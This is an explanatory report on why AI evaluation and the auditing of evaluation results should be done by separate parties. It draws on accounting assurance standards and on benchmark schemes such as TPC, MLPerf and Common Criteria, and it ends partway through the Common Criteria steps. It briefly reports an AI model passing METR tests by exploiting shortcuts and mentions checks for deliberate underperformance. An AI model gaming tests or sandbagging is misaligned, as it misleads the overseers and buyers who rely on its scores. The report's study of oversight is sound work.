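# The separation of AI evaluation from independent auditing

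## What is the difference between evaluating an AI system and auditing the evaluation?

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do or how it behaves. In an audit, someone other than the evaluator examines whether people can rely on a reported result or claim. AI developers usually publish evaluation results when they release a model, and buyers, insurers and governments use those results to make decisions, though few of them could repeat the tests. The same difficulty arose in accounting, laboratory testing and product certification long before AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

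Suppose a developer reports that its new model solves 360 of 500 programming tasks, or 72%. The evaluator, here a team inside the developer, chose the tasks, ran the model on them and scored the answers. The team also had to make many small decisions, such as how many attempts to allow per task, whether the model could run its own code before answering, and what to do about a run that crashed halfway. Each decision can change the score, even if the team makes it honestly.

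An auditor arrives later and starts from the claim. The questions would be something like these:

- Did the team test the model that customers can now use, or an earlier or differently configured version?
- Does the 72% take in every run, or did someone drop the bad ones, or repeat the whole test and report the best attempt?
- Do the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did on each task, bear out the 360 passes?
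- Had the model met the tasks or their answers during training?

Evaluation and auditing differ in what they examine. The evaluator studies the model and produces a number, which the auditor then checks against the records behind it to give an opinion on whether it is sound. Both jobs can involve running tests, since the auditor may well rerun some of the tasks.

### The basic terms

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a common vocabulary for testing, auditing and certifying from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines testing as determining some characteristic of an object by a set procedure. This is what the developer's team did. It defines an audit as gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far the object meets stated requirements. Those requirements have to exist before the audit begins, or the auditor would not know what information to collect.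 To audit the 72%, the auditor therefore needs a statement of what would make it correct, which specifies the model version, the tasks and the scoring rules, and requires every run to be included.

Verification is narrower than auditing and means checking whether one specific claim is true. ISO/IEC use the word for past events and results already obtained, and use "validation" for confirming that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. For example, "The model solved 360 of these 500 tasks in March" is a claim to verify, while "The model will cope with our company's code" is a claim to validate. An audit typically involves several verifications and then an overall judgement based on them.

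Readers of an audit report want assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim they cannot check themselves. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for accountants who check things other than company accounts, and it sets out two levels of assurance. In a "reasonable assurance" engagement, the accountant gives a positive opinion, in effect that the developer has stated the 72% properly. In a "limited assurance" engagement, the accountant does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that casts doubt on the figure. A hurried reader may confuse the two. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors examine samples and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

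Certification is a written statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. If a developer issues such a statement about its own model, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial. It does not cover individual scores, so an accredited laboratory can still report a wrong one.

### Who claims, who checks and who relies

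An assurance engagement has at least three parties, which the IAASB calls the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. In the example, the developer is responsible for the model and makes the claim, the auditor is the practitioner, and the users are whoever will act on the 72% figure, such as a bank choosing a coding assistant. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) stresses in *The five elements* that at least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. If the developer commissions a check and keeps the report to itself, it may learn something, but the check gives nobody else more confidence in the claim.

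Accountants also distinguish assurance from a similar kind of work called an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement. For example, a developer might pay a firm to rerun fifty named tasks and report how many gave the same result. Readers of that report must draw their own conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides what to examine and is responsible for the conclusion.

There can be a separate fourth role, which the IAASB calls the "measurer or evaluator". This party applies the criteria (here the tasks and scoring rules) to the thing under examination. Accountants call the work an attestation engagement when someone other than the practitioner does the measuring, and a direct engagement when the practitioner does it. They recognise an added risk in direct engagements, because the practitioner may measure wrongly. Both types are legitimate, and the accounting rules do not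 by themselves forbid one firm to measure and then vouch for the measurement, so the case for separating the two has to rest on more than definitions.

Evaluating an AI system and auditing the evaluation require different skills. An evaluator has to know the subject. Assurance practitioners have their own techniques for planning, gathering and weighing evidence, and they may bring in a subject expert, but they alone remain responsible for the conclusion. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar distinction for AI. Technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, while assurance professionals understand governance, internal controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in presenting assurance professionals as important, but the point fits the older standard.

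The terms "first party", "second party" and "third party" describe how the person doing the work is related to what is being examined. A first party provides the thing under examination, or is itself under examination. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a customer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. ISO/IEC base the distinction on control rather than employment, so an outside consultant who carries out internal audits under the developer's direction still counts as first party. They also list consumer-protection regulators among the organisations that represent users, which would put some government testers in the second-party group.

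Writers on AI often use "third party" loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes third parties as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that includes a colleague from another department, but the paper clearly means people outside the organisation, since it contrasts its approach with internal checks. Below, a third party is an organisation that neither makes nor buys the system.

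Where someone stands is a separate matter from what they do, and any combination is possible:

| | Evaluates the model | Audits the reported result |
|---|---|---|
| First party | The developer's test team runs the 500 tasks | The developer's internal audit staff go through the team's logs |
| Second party | A bank runs the tasks before buying | The bank sends someone to inspect the developer's records |
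| Third party | An outside laboratory runs the tasks | An independent firm examines the records of whoever ran them |

People easily confuse the two entries in the bottom row. If the developer hires an outside laboratory and the laboratory reports 72%, readers have good reason to trust that figure more than one the developer produced itself, but nobody has audited it. The laboratory may have received the wrong version of the model or lost some runs, and all four of the auditor's questions are still unanswered.

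### Integrity and validity

If those questions all get satisfactory answers, the 72% has integrity, meaning that the evaluator obtained it honestly and correctly. A buyer may still wonder whether the model is any good at programming. That is a question of validity, which is whether the score shows the competence that someone uses it to claim. If all 500 tasks ask for short functions with clear instructions, a flawless set of records supports the claim that the model solves 72% of these tasks, but gives very little support to the claim that it can do a software engineer's job.

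*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, treats construct validity as the degree to which a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is evidence for a claim about the underlying ability. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general capability.

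*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly while missing much of the ability it is meant to measure. An auditor who reruns the 500 tasks and gets 72% again has learned a good deal about the evaluation's integrity but almost nothing about its validity.

Auditors usually cover integrity because their opinion is about a reported outcome measured against given criteria. If a developer reports 360 passes out of 500, or 72%, but the transcripts show that 20 of those passes were really failures, the correct figure is 340, or 68%. Accountants call this gap a misstatement. The auditor then has to judge whether it is material, meaning whether four percentage points could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people relying on the figure. If the developer instead chose an unrepresentative set of tasks and reported the result accurately, the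 figure contains no such error.

Auditors still have to give validity some attention. Under the IAASB rules, the practitioner has to determine whether the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Relevance and completeness come close to validity, because criteria are incomplete if they leave out something that would affect the users' decisions. If the criteria suit only part of the subject, the practitioner can limit the engagement to that part and may need to make the limit clear in the report. An auditor might therefore accept the developer's claim only as a claim about short, well-specified functions.

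How closely an auditor must examine the criteria depends partly on where they came from. Practitioners may presume that criteria from law, or from recognised expert bodies with a transparent process, are suitable if they are relevant to the users' needs and nothing suggests otherwise. Criteria written for a particular occasion need more scrutiny. Many AI benchmarks are probably more like this second kind, so an auditor following the rule would have to examine the 500 tasks carefully, and would need to know something about programming.

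The question about training data belongs partly to each side. If the model had already seen the tasks, the 72% score would overstate what it can do with new ones, even if the team ran and scored everything correctly. This is a validity problem, but the evidence for it is in the developer's training records, so an auditor with access to them is better placed to find it than an outside critic of the benchmark.

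Some authors would give auditors a larger role. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take from aviation the condition that evidence must come from the same level as the requirement. A claim about a whole system then needs a test of the whole system, so a test of the bare model would not support a claim about a coding assistant built around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to safeguard validity and to be able to set their own metrics and criteria rather than just confirm the ones a company has picked. This is attractive because a company that chooses its own test can pass it honestly and still mislead, but it means the auditor takes over part of the evaluator's job.

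### How usage varies

Writers on AI define these words differently, and they disagree most about "audit". Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, combined with third-party evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Both verification and evaluation rely on deep access to non-public information, and the proposal grades the resulting confidence in four AI Assurance Levels. An auditor of this kind would check the 72% and might also run new tests and examine how the company decides that a model is ready for release. Brundage and colleagues also use "evaluation" broadly, to cover the analysis of organisations as well as models, and an accountant would call some of that work auditing.

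Other papers use "audit" and "evaluation" almost as synonyms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, and gives as an example the news organisation ProPublica's work on an American algorithm for predicting reoffending. Under the definitions in this report, that work is an evaluation because ProPublica's reporters measured how the algorithm behaved. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also counts bias auditing as a form of AI evaluation.

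Kim and colleagues draw a different distinction, between audit and assurance. They use "audit" for an examination of an AI system's outcomes, which mostly happens after deployment and tends to be punitive. Assurance also examines how the system is built, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that others have used "audit" for much of what they call assurance.

Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for audits that deal with how AI systems fit together with other components, and kept 58. They chose not to prescribe what "AI audit" should mean. Nearly two thirds of the 58 propose or conceptualise an audit approach rather than apply an existing one.

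Policy documents also use the two terms loosely. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 refers to an external "auditor or evaluator", as if either would do (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of governance instruments, distinguishes evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about it hold. The survey classes capability tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evaluation, and audits and certification as verification. It still treats the two as one area because the instruments often do.

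From here on, this report uses the terms much as that survey does. The evaluator runs the test and reports the result, and a separate auditor checks the evaluator's work and records. These are roles, so one organisation may be an evaluator in one engagement and an auditor in another. The report calls people who ran the tests themselves evaluators, even if they described their work as an audit.

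## Why should the party that measures not also vouch for the measurement?

The argument for having one party measure and another check is that people judge their own work poorly and often stand to lose money from a bad result. Outsiders cannot see enough of a test to notice when either problem has distorted it.

### Checking one's own work

Suppose the team that reported the 72% rechecks its figures before the model's release. Weeks earlier, it excluded runs that crashed because of a fault in the test machinery. If that was a mistake, the team will probably repeat it, since it still has the same reasons for thinking the decision was right. Someone might also notice the mistake and keep quiet, but the argument does not depend on dishonesty.

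IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, calls this a self-review threat, the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement on which their present work relies. The definition covers earlier judgements by anyone at the same firm, so giving the check to a colleague does not help much. IESBA also lists biases that can distort a professional's judgement, including confirmation bias (giving more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief), overconfidence and groupthink. Brundage and colleagues worry about groupthink in particular, because members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves.

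Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who build a model often also evaluate it, at least during training, and may unintentionally play down worrying results. Before release, a developer may have a separate team test the model with prompts the builders have not seen. That reduces the problem, but both teams still work for the same company.

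Evaluators can catch their own errors. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for outside evaluators, describes a case involving METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems. METR's initial results suggested that OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 could do tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human review during METR's own evaluation then showed that the model had passed some of the tests by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. But if METR had skipped that review, its readers would have had no way to tell that the first estimate was about double the corrected one.

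### Money

A disappointing score can cost a developer sales. The developer wants a high score on a programming test but a low one on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a high score there may oblige it to add safeguards or hold the model back. Schuett notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have committed, in their published safety frameworks, to pause if their safeguards are inadequate for what a model can do. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

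Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They take the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work while commercial pressure overrides safety concerns.

Outside evaluators also have a stake in the result, since they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it never makes payment depend on the result of an assessment, and that some assessors decline payment. This policy rules out paying for a favorable result, but evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason to be lenient. OpenAI also reviews and approves assessors' publications before they appear, to protect confidential information and check facts.

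IESBA calls this kind of pressure a self-interest threat: a financial or other interest may sway the accountant's judgement. Its code has five threats to independence in all, and the remaining three can also affect people who test AI:

- Advocacy: an accountant promotes a client's position so far as to lose objectivity. An evaluator who helps to present a model's scores at its launch runs this risk. Employees have more latitude, because IESBA lets accountants promote their employer's position as long as they say nothing false or misleading, so nobody should expect a developer's own report to be neutral.
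- Familiarity: after a long or close relationship, an accountant becomes too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters an accountant from acting objectively. For an evaluator this might be the fear of losing early access to models.

A threat to independence does not automatically disqualify an accountant. The accountant must consider whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the threat acceptable and, if not, remove its cause, apply safeguards or decline the work. IESBA requires both "independence of mind" and "independence in appearance", and the second matters a great deal to a buyer who has never met the evaluator. Handing the check to a separate party removes the cause of self-review but does much less about familiarity or intimidation, since an outside auditor can also befriend a client or fear losing it.

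### What outsiders cannot see

A buyer sees the 72% and perhaps a paragraph on method. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public can rarely learn the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The conditions can change the result considerably. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks, it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). According to OpenAI, this improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Two honest evaluators could therefore publish quite different figures for the same model, and a reader who did not know the budgets would struggle to interpret either.

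The same gap exists inside companies. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) write in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that directors, senior managers and employees on other projects cannot easily tell whether a company is following its own safety rules. Schuett treats the board's position as a principal–agent problem, in which one party is responsible for an outcome but relies on another that knows more. The board must oversee risk, but its part-time members learn about it from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

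Hidden information can also put careful developers at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues argue that a responsible developer pays for good safety work while a less cautious rival spends less and makes similar claims. If buyers cannot tell them apart, the extra care earns little commercial reward. An honest developer therefore has its own reason to want an auditor, provided its competitors are audited too. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work, especially in frontier AI, where developers may know things that regulators do not.

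### An incentive example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has tested a model and found a bad result. If it reports this honestly, the developer will send it less work, and it expects to lose 500 in future fees. If it falsely reports a good result and somebody later exposes it, it expects to lose 5,000 through lawsuits and departing clients. If nobody finds out, it loses nothing.

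Call the chance of exposure *p*. A false report has an expected cost of *p* × 5,000, while an honest one costs 500. Honesty is cheaper only if

*p* × 5,000 > 500, that is, *p* > 1 in 10.

Suppose that without any audit the chance of exposure is 4%. A false report then has an expected cost of 200, and the evaluator is 300 better off lying. Now suppose an auditor examines a random one in five of the evaluator's results and detects half of the false ones it examines, so the audit has a 10% chance of exposing any particular false report. If the two routes to exposure are independent, the overall chance is 1 − (0.96 × 0.90), or 13.6%, and the expected cost of lying rises to 680. The evaluator is now 180 worse off lying, even though the audit catches only one in ten false reports.

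The threshold is the fees at risk divided by the loss on exposure. If one large client provides most of the evaluator's income and 2,500 is at stake, the threshold is 50%, and the same spot checks are far from enough. Brundage and colleagues use the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to illustrate what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The same calculation would apply to an auditor of AI evaluations, which is why it matters who pays the auditor and why Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors".

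The example leaves out people who are honest even against their own interests, and it leaves out honest mistakes. An audit can still help with mistakes, by finding them or by making people more careful. Homewood and colleagues cite research from outside AI in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. They add that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers, although some may censor themselves in front of an outsider.

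### Four ways to divide the work

| Who tests | Who checks | What nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its internal audit team | Whether the team felt free to criticise its employer |
| The developer | An outside auditor | Whatever the developer discarded or never recorded |
| An outside evaluator | Nobody | The evaluator's scoring, any lost runs, and whether the developer later released the model it had supplied |
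| An outside evaluator | A second outsider | The auditor's own work, and any blind spots that both outsiders share |

**The developer's internal audit team checks its tests.** In corporate governance, an internal audit team reports directly to the board and is independent of senior management. Many listed companies, especially in finance, follow the Three Lines Model, in which operating staff manage the risks in their work, specialists such as compliance officers support and challenge them, and internal auditors give the board an independent view. Schuett explains that the chief risk officer reports to the board on the level of risk, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

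Schuett suggests that an AI developer's internal auditors examine how the company chooses which evaluations to run, oversee discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. These auditors can see much that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. However, senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, so Schuett regards outside auditors as an important complement. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, favour a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. Full outsourcing raises fewer doubts about independence but exposes more sensitive information.

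In 2023 Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function. The signatories of the White House accord have since agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A committee of the board would receive reports from both.

**A developer can run its own tests and have outsiders review them.** Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI had its own staff test whether a malicious person could retrain it into something dangerous. The experiments needed infrastructure that few outsiders have. Over several weeks, outside assessors reviewed the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. This comes close to an audit, but the assessors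 also advised OpenAI on how to improve the work. If they later had to give an opinion on the finished experiments, they would face a self-review threat of their own.

An outside laboratory can test a model without anyone checking its work. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave early versions to several laboratories, which used their own methods to test for deception, skill at cyberattacks and other risks. Readers of such results depend on the laboratory's scoring instead of the developer's.

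Using one outside organisation to test and another to check requires the least trust. An outside laboratory would run the 500 programming tasks, and a separate firm would review its logs. Both would still need the developer's cooperation, and few organisations can do either job. If the same few groups keep reviewing one another, familiarity again threatens their independence.

For a single important test, the last arrangement is probably the best. But a developer may run hundreds of tests before a release, and outsiders cannot repeat them all. An outside auditor who can inspect the records of any test without warning may improve the reliability of the whole set more than a laboratory that runs three tests of its own would.

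### The case against separation

The most obvious objection is cost and delay. Homewood and colleagues count the time of managers, lawyers and interviewed staff as well as the reviewer's fees. Some of these costs are fixed regardless of the review's size, so they burden small companies most. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, which leaves little time for a review lasting several weeks. Schuett thinks internal audit could have delayed GPT-4 by further weeks or months, on top of the six months OpenAI had already spent on safety work.

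Some of this can be answered. An auditor can work from samples, as in the invented example, and can examine slow-changing company procedures without delaying each release. Rushing is expensive too. Schuett recalls that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But every audit costs money, and if only the responsible companies pay for one, those companies fall behind the others.

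Critics also fear a loss of expertise, since the people who built a test usually understand it best, but those people would keep testing while someone else examines the results. A stronger objection is that few people know both AI and auditing, and the time they spend checking other people's tests is time they can't spend running new ones. Auditors who lack the expertise may resort to ticking boxes, which would give readers confidence with little reason for it.

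Duplicated work is a problem in large companies. Schuett describes boards that suffer from "assurance fatigue" when several teams report to them without coordination, and important risks can go unchecked by any team. The usual remedy is to plan the checks together and share findings. An auditor also need not repeat every test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, suggests focusing reruns on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

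Security is another worry, because reviewers may see information that would help a thief or a competitor. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as supervised document rooms and a log of every file a reviewer opens. They also expect reviews to uncover weaknesses that a company could fix.

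There is a good argument for relying on outside testing instead of a separate audit when anybody can use the model and the test is cheap to run, because other researchers can repeat the work and will tend to find mistakes. If an independent laboratory reaches the developer's conclusion by a different method, this is arguably better evidence than an inspection of the developer's paperwork. The argument is weaker for an unreleased model or an expensive test. There may be only one outside result, which nobody else can repeat, and if it disagrees with the developer's figure, somebody still has to go through both sets of records to find out why.

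### The developers' position

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work, and it recommends them "where appropriate". Its member companies use them to confirm that their own tests were sound, to test the model by different methods, or to bring in skills and staff they lack. Only the first of these is auditing in the sense used here. The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch errors in how a team carried them out, and that a review of documents shows the intended design but may miss what happens in practice.

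Hardly any advocates of separation want companies to stop testing their own models, so the disagreement with them is about who counts as independent. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a company's own staff can carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work. Under the accountants' definition, employees who judge a colleague's earlier work still face a self-review threat. The Forum also leaves the timing and depth of outside work largely to the developer, so a company could ask for confirmation only where it expects to do well.

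OpenAI goes into more detail about what outside evaluators should report. They should state the claim the test supports, which version of the system they tested, what tools and safeguards it had, and how much time and computing they allowed. They should also explain how they checked for distortions such as contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. If performance was still improving when the budget ran out, they should present the result as a lower bound.

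Much of this is sound and would give an auditor definite statements to check, but some of it also gives the developer influence over the test. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because a bare interface can understate what a model can do. This makes a test for dangerous abilities stricter, but in a product comparison it also helps OpenAI's models look their best. OpenAI leaves the validity checks to the evaluators who ran the test and does not propose that anyone else review their records.

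## How do computer benchmarks and security certification divide the work?

Computer companies published doubtful test scores long before AI developers did, and they have spent nearly forty years arguing about who should check them. Three schemes that came out of those arguments, two for speed and one for security, divide the work differently:

| Scheme | Who runs the test | Who checks it | Who settles a dispute |
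|---|---|---|---|
| TPC (database speed) | The vendor | A certified auditor, then rival vendors | A vote of the member companies |
| MLPerf (speed of AI hardware) | The vendor | Rival vendors, and occasionally an auditor | A vote of the vendors in that round |
| Common Criteria (security products) | An accredited laboratory | A certification body, usually national | The same certification body |

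### Database speed: the TPC

In the 1980s banks and shops began to process customers' transactions as they happened, and computer vendors competed over whose system handled the most per second. They quoted scores on TP1, an IBM test that imitated cash-machine withdrawals. According to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), TP1 left out the network and the people at the terminals, which inflated the scores, and nobody supervised the runs. The press and buyers gave the claims little credit, and vendors felt their competitors' claims were ruining everyone's credibility.

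In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a better test, DebitCredit, which put the network and the users back in. It limited response times and required vendors to state the full cost of the system, including five years' maintenance. But vendors often dropped the requirements that slowed them down and still published their scores. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which would own the tests and the rules for publishing results.

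The TPC issued its first benchmark in 1989 and made vendors disclose all their testing data. Rivals complained about what they found in the reports, but the council had no procedure for handling complaints and spent 1990 and 1991 building one. In 1993 a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database purely to raise its TPC score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and Shanley grants that it had some justification. The TPC never ruled on the case, but it banned "benchmark specials", features that are meant mainly to raise a score and have no use in real work.

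The council also decided that challenges after publication came too late, since by then the false claim had already hurt competitors. From late 1993 it required a certified auditor to approve every result before publication. Shanley, writing on the council's behalf, judges that the auditors stopped most bad results, but does not say how many they rejected.

The rules have grown since then. TPC (2024) may require a would-be auditor to pass a written exam with at least 85%, after which the candidate normally works under an existing auditor, faces an interview and needs a vote of the member companies. The council's best-known benchmark, TPC-C, imitates a wholesale supplier whose staff enter orders, take payments and check stock. The score is the number of new orders the system handles per minute. A vendor who wants to publish one goes through these steps:

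1. The vendor chooses an auditor from the TPC's list and agrees a fee. According to TPC's *Submission Checklist*, this has to happen before any performance runs. The auditor may have no other financial interest in the result and may not have advised the vendor on performance for that benchmark.
2. The auditor decides how much to examine. A full audit assumes nothing from earlier audits and needs direct access to the vendor's staff and machines, sometimes in person. An updated audit concentrates on what has changed since the last one. A projected score far above earlier results is one reason to look harder.
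3. The vendor runs the test and the auditor works through a checklist.
4. The vendor writes a full disclosure report, which includes a signed letter with the auditor's opinion. It files the report and pays a fee ($1,250 for members and $2,500 for others), and the TPC lists the result.
5. For 60 days, any member may challenge any part of the result.

The TPC specification gives the auditor a concrete checklist. The auditor verifies that the database had the right size, that the input was random and that the system had reached a steady speed before timing began. If the vendor declared some processors switched off, the auditor checks that they did no work. About one order in a hundred must contain a nonexistent item number, so that the system has to undo a half-finished order, and the auditor confirms that the share of these orders was between 0.9% and 1.1%.

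The full disclosure report must contain enough detail for another member to reproduce the test. It includes the program code, every setting the vendor changed from the default, diagrams of the equipment, the database design and graphs of response times. Rivals may copy the tuning for their own TPC runs, so a vendor that discovers a legitimate trick cannot keep it to itself for long.

If a rival objects to a result, the vendor has seven days to answer. A Technical Advisory Board of seven member representatives then hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the full council votes. A result fails if the combined effect of its violations is more than 2% of the speed or of the price for that speed. It also fails if the system would not work correctly in the business the test imitates, whatever the effect on speed. These rules resemble the accounting idea of a material misstatement, with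 a numerical threshold added. The review continues even if the vendor withdraws the result.

TPC acknowledges that an audit "does not guarantee compliance". Its rules also leave a gap, because the auditor must keep what the vendor discloses confidential until the vendor files the result. TPC urges vendors to let auditors discuss violations they find in unpublished tests, but vendors can refuse, so outsiders may never hear of a run that failed its audit.

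### Microsoft's withdrawn record

In February 2000 Bill Gates launched Windows 2000 with record TPC-C scores, which Microsoft and the computer maker Compaq had achieved on a cluster of servers. In late June the TPC disqualified the scores. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Resubmits Withdrawn Benchmarks* explains that a challenger had cited a rule about primary keys, the fields that uniquely identify each record in a database. Microsoft's software could not change a primary key when the database was spread over several servers.

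Microsoft called this a technicality. It reran the tests in July with a new audit, and the 12-server system went from 227,079 orders a minute to 229,913 on the same processors, a gain of about 1%. Faster processors brought it to 262,243. By then IBM had taken the record with 440,879, after adding the missing ability to its own database software so that it could submit a result.

The original error had little to do with speed, but an auditor had approved the February results that contained it. Within a month of the ruling, vendors withdrew ten other TPC-C results that used Oracle and Sybase databases, some from as early as 1996. If those results broke the same rule, as the timing suggests, auditors had been passing the same fault for four years until a challenge from within the council exposed it. Some trade reporters named Oracle as the challenger. A commercial rival may make a poor auditor,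 but it has a strong reason to read several hundred pages of a competitor's disclosure report.

### AI hardware: MLPerf

MLPerf relies on rivals much more heavily. It measures how fast computer systems train or run AI models, and is managed by the industry consortium MLCommons. In the main "closed" division, everyone runs an equivalent of the same model on the same data and must reach a set accuracy, so that differences in the score come from the hardware and the software around it. Vendors test their own systems, but in the tests of running models, an MLCommons program called LoadGen sends the questions, times the answers and writes the logs.

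The May 2024 version of MLCommons's submission rules sets out a four-week process. All submitters upload their code and logs by the same deadline and can then see each other's. In the first week they look for violations, and each company must review at least one other submission. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. In the second week, a committee made up mainly of the submitters settles objections by consensus or by a vote, with one vote per company. In the third week, the owner of a faulty submission fixes it, withdraws it or moves it to the looser "open" division. MLCommons publishes everything together in the fourth week.

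Companies may vote on complaints about their own entries. The rules justify this by "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest", on the ground that competitors are on the committee too. The arrangement probably works well when a single company cheats, since every other company wants to catch it and has engineers who can read the code. It offers much less protection against a shortcut that most submitters use. The deliberations are confidential, so the public can't observe them.

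Submitters also have to run compliance tests on their closed-division systems and hand in the logs. Each test targets a particular way of cheating:

- **TEST01** checks accuracy during the speed run. LoadGen normally discards the answers in a speed run, because recording them would slow the system down. A vendor could exploit this by running a cruder, faster model whenever only speed counts. In TEST01, LoadGen records a random sample of the answers, and a script compares them with those from the separate accuracy run.
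- **TEST04** looks for stored answers. LoadGen draws its questions at random from a fairly small set, so some come up more than once, and a system could save work by keeping earlier answers. The test times one run in which every question is different and another in which questions repeat. If the second is much faster, the system is probably reusing answers.
- **TEST05** changes the random seed, the number that fixes the order of the questions. A vendor who had tuned its system to the official order would lose speed.

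The list of required tests changes over time. In May 2024 the image-recognition model ResNet-50 needed all three tests, but MLCommons instructions from February 2025 require only TEST01 and TEST04. The language model Llama 2 70B had its own test, TEST06, and two of the nine models in the 2024 list, GPT-J and Stable Diffusion XL, had none. The submitter runs these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than a surprise inspection. If a test reveals a problem, the submitter has to explain it to the committee.

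MLPerf also audits a few submissions. The rules for its tests of running models have allowed up to two audits a round, one of a submission drawn at random and one that the committee may choose. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines*, last updated in October 2022, the auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, then either connects to the tested system remotely or dictates commands for the company's staff to type on a shared screen. The auditor compares the hardware and software with the submission and has the benchmarks run again. This takes at least four hours and can take several days. Sharing a screen is clearly the weaker method, since the auditor has to trust that the screen belongs to the right machine.

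If a violation changes performance by less than 2% in total, the committee may let it pass on condition that the company corrects it next time. After publication, members can object to a result if correcting it would cut performance by more than 5%, and MLCommons then appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest. In the first round of tests for running models, in 2019, 14 organisations submitted more than 600 results and the reviewers cleared 595. A company that runs MLPerf without submitting to review may still publish its score, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require it to disclose that the result is unverified.

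### Security products: Common Criteria

Rivals can try to reproduce a speed test's result, but security can't be measured that way, and a competitor's opinion of a firewall's security would not be worth much. Governments therefore built a scheme in which two outside bodies examine the product, one after the other. Its rulebook, the Common Criteria, merged American, Canadian and European security standards in the 1990s and is now an international standard. Vendors use it for smart cards, operating systems and network equipment, often because government buyers require a certificate.

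1. The vendor writes a "security target", a document that names the exact product version, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. For many kinds of product, governments and industry groups have already written a standard set of requirements, known as a protection profile.
2. The vendor hires a laboratory. The laboratory needs accreditation, under the international standards for testing laboratories, and the approval of the certification body.
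3. The certification body accepts the project and assigns its own staff to follow it.
4. The laboratory studies the design documents, repeats some of the vendor's tests, adds its own and tries to break in. A common methodology prescribes the tasks. When it finds a fault, the vendor can repair the product and try again.
5. The laboratory sends a detailed technical report, most of it confidential, to the certification body.
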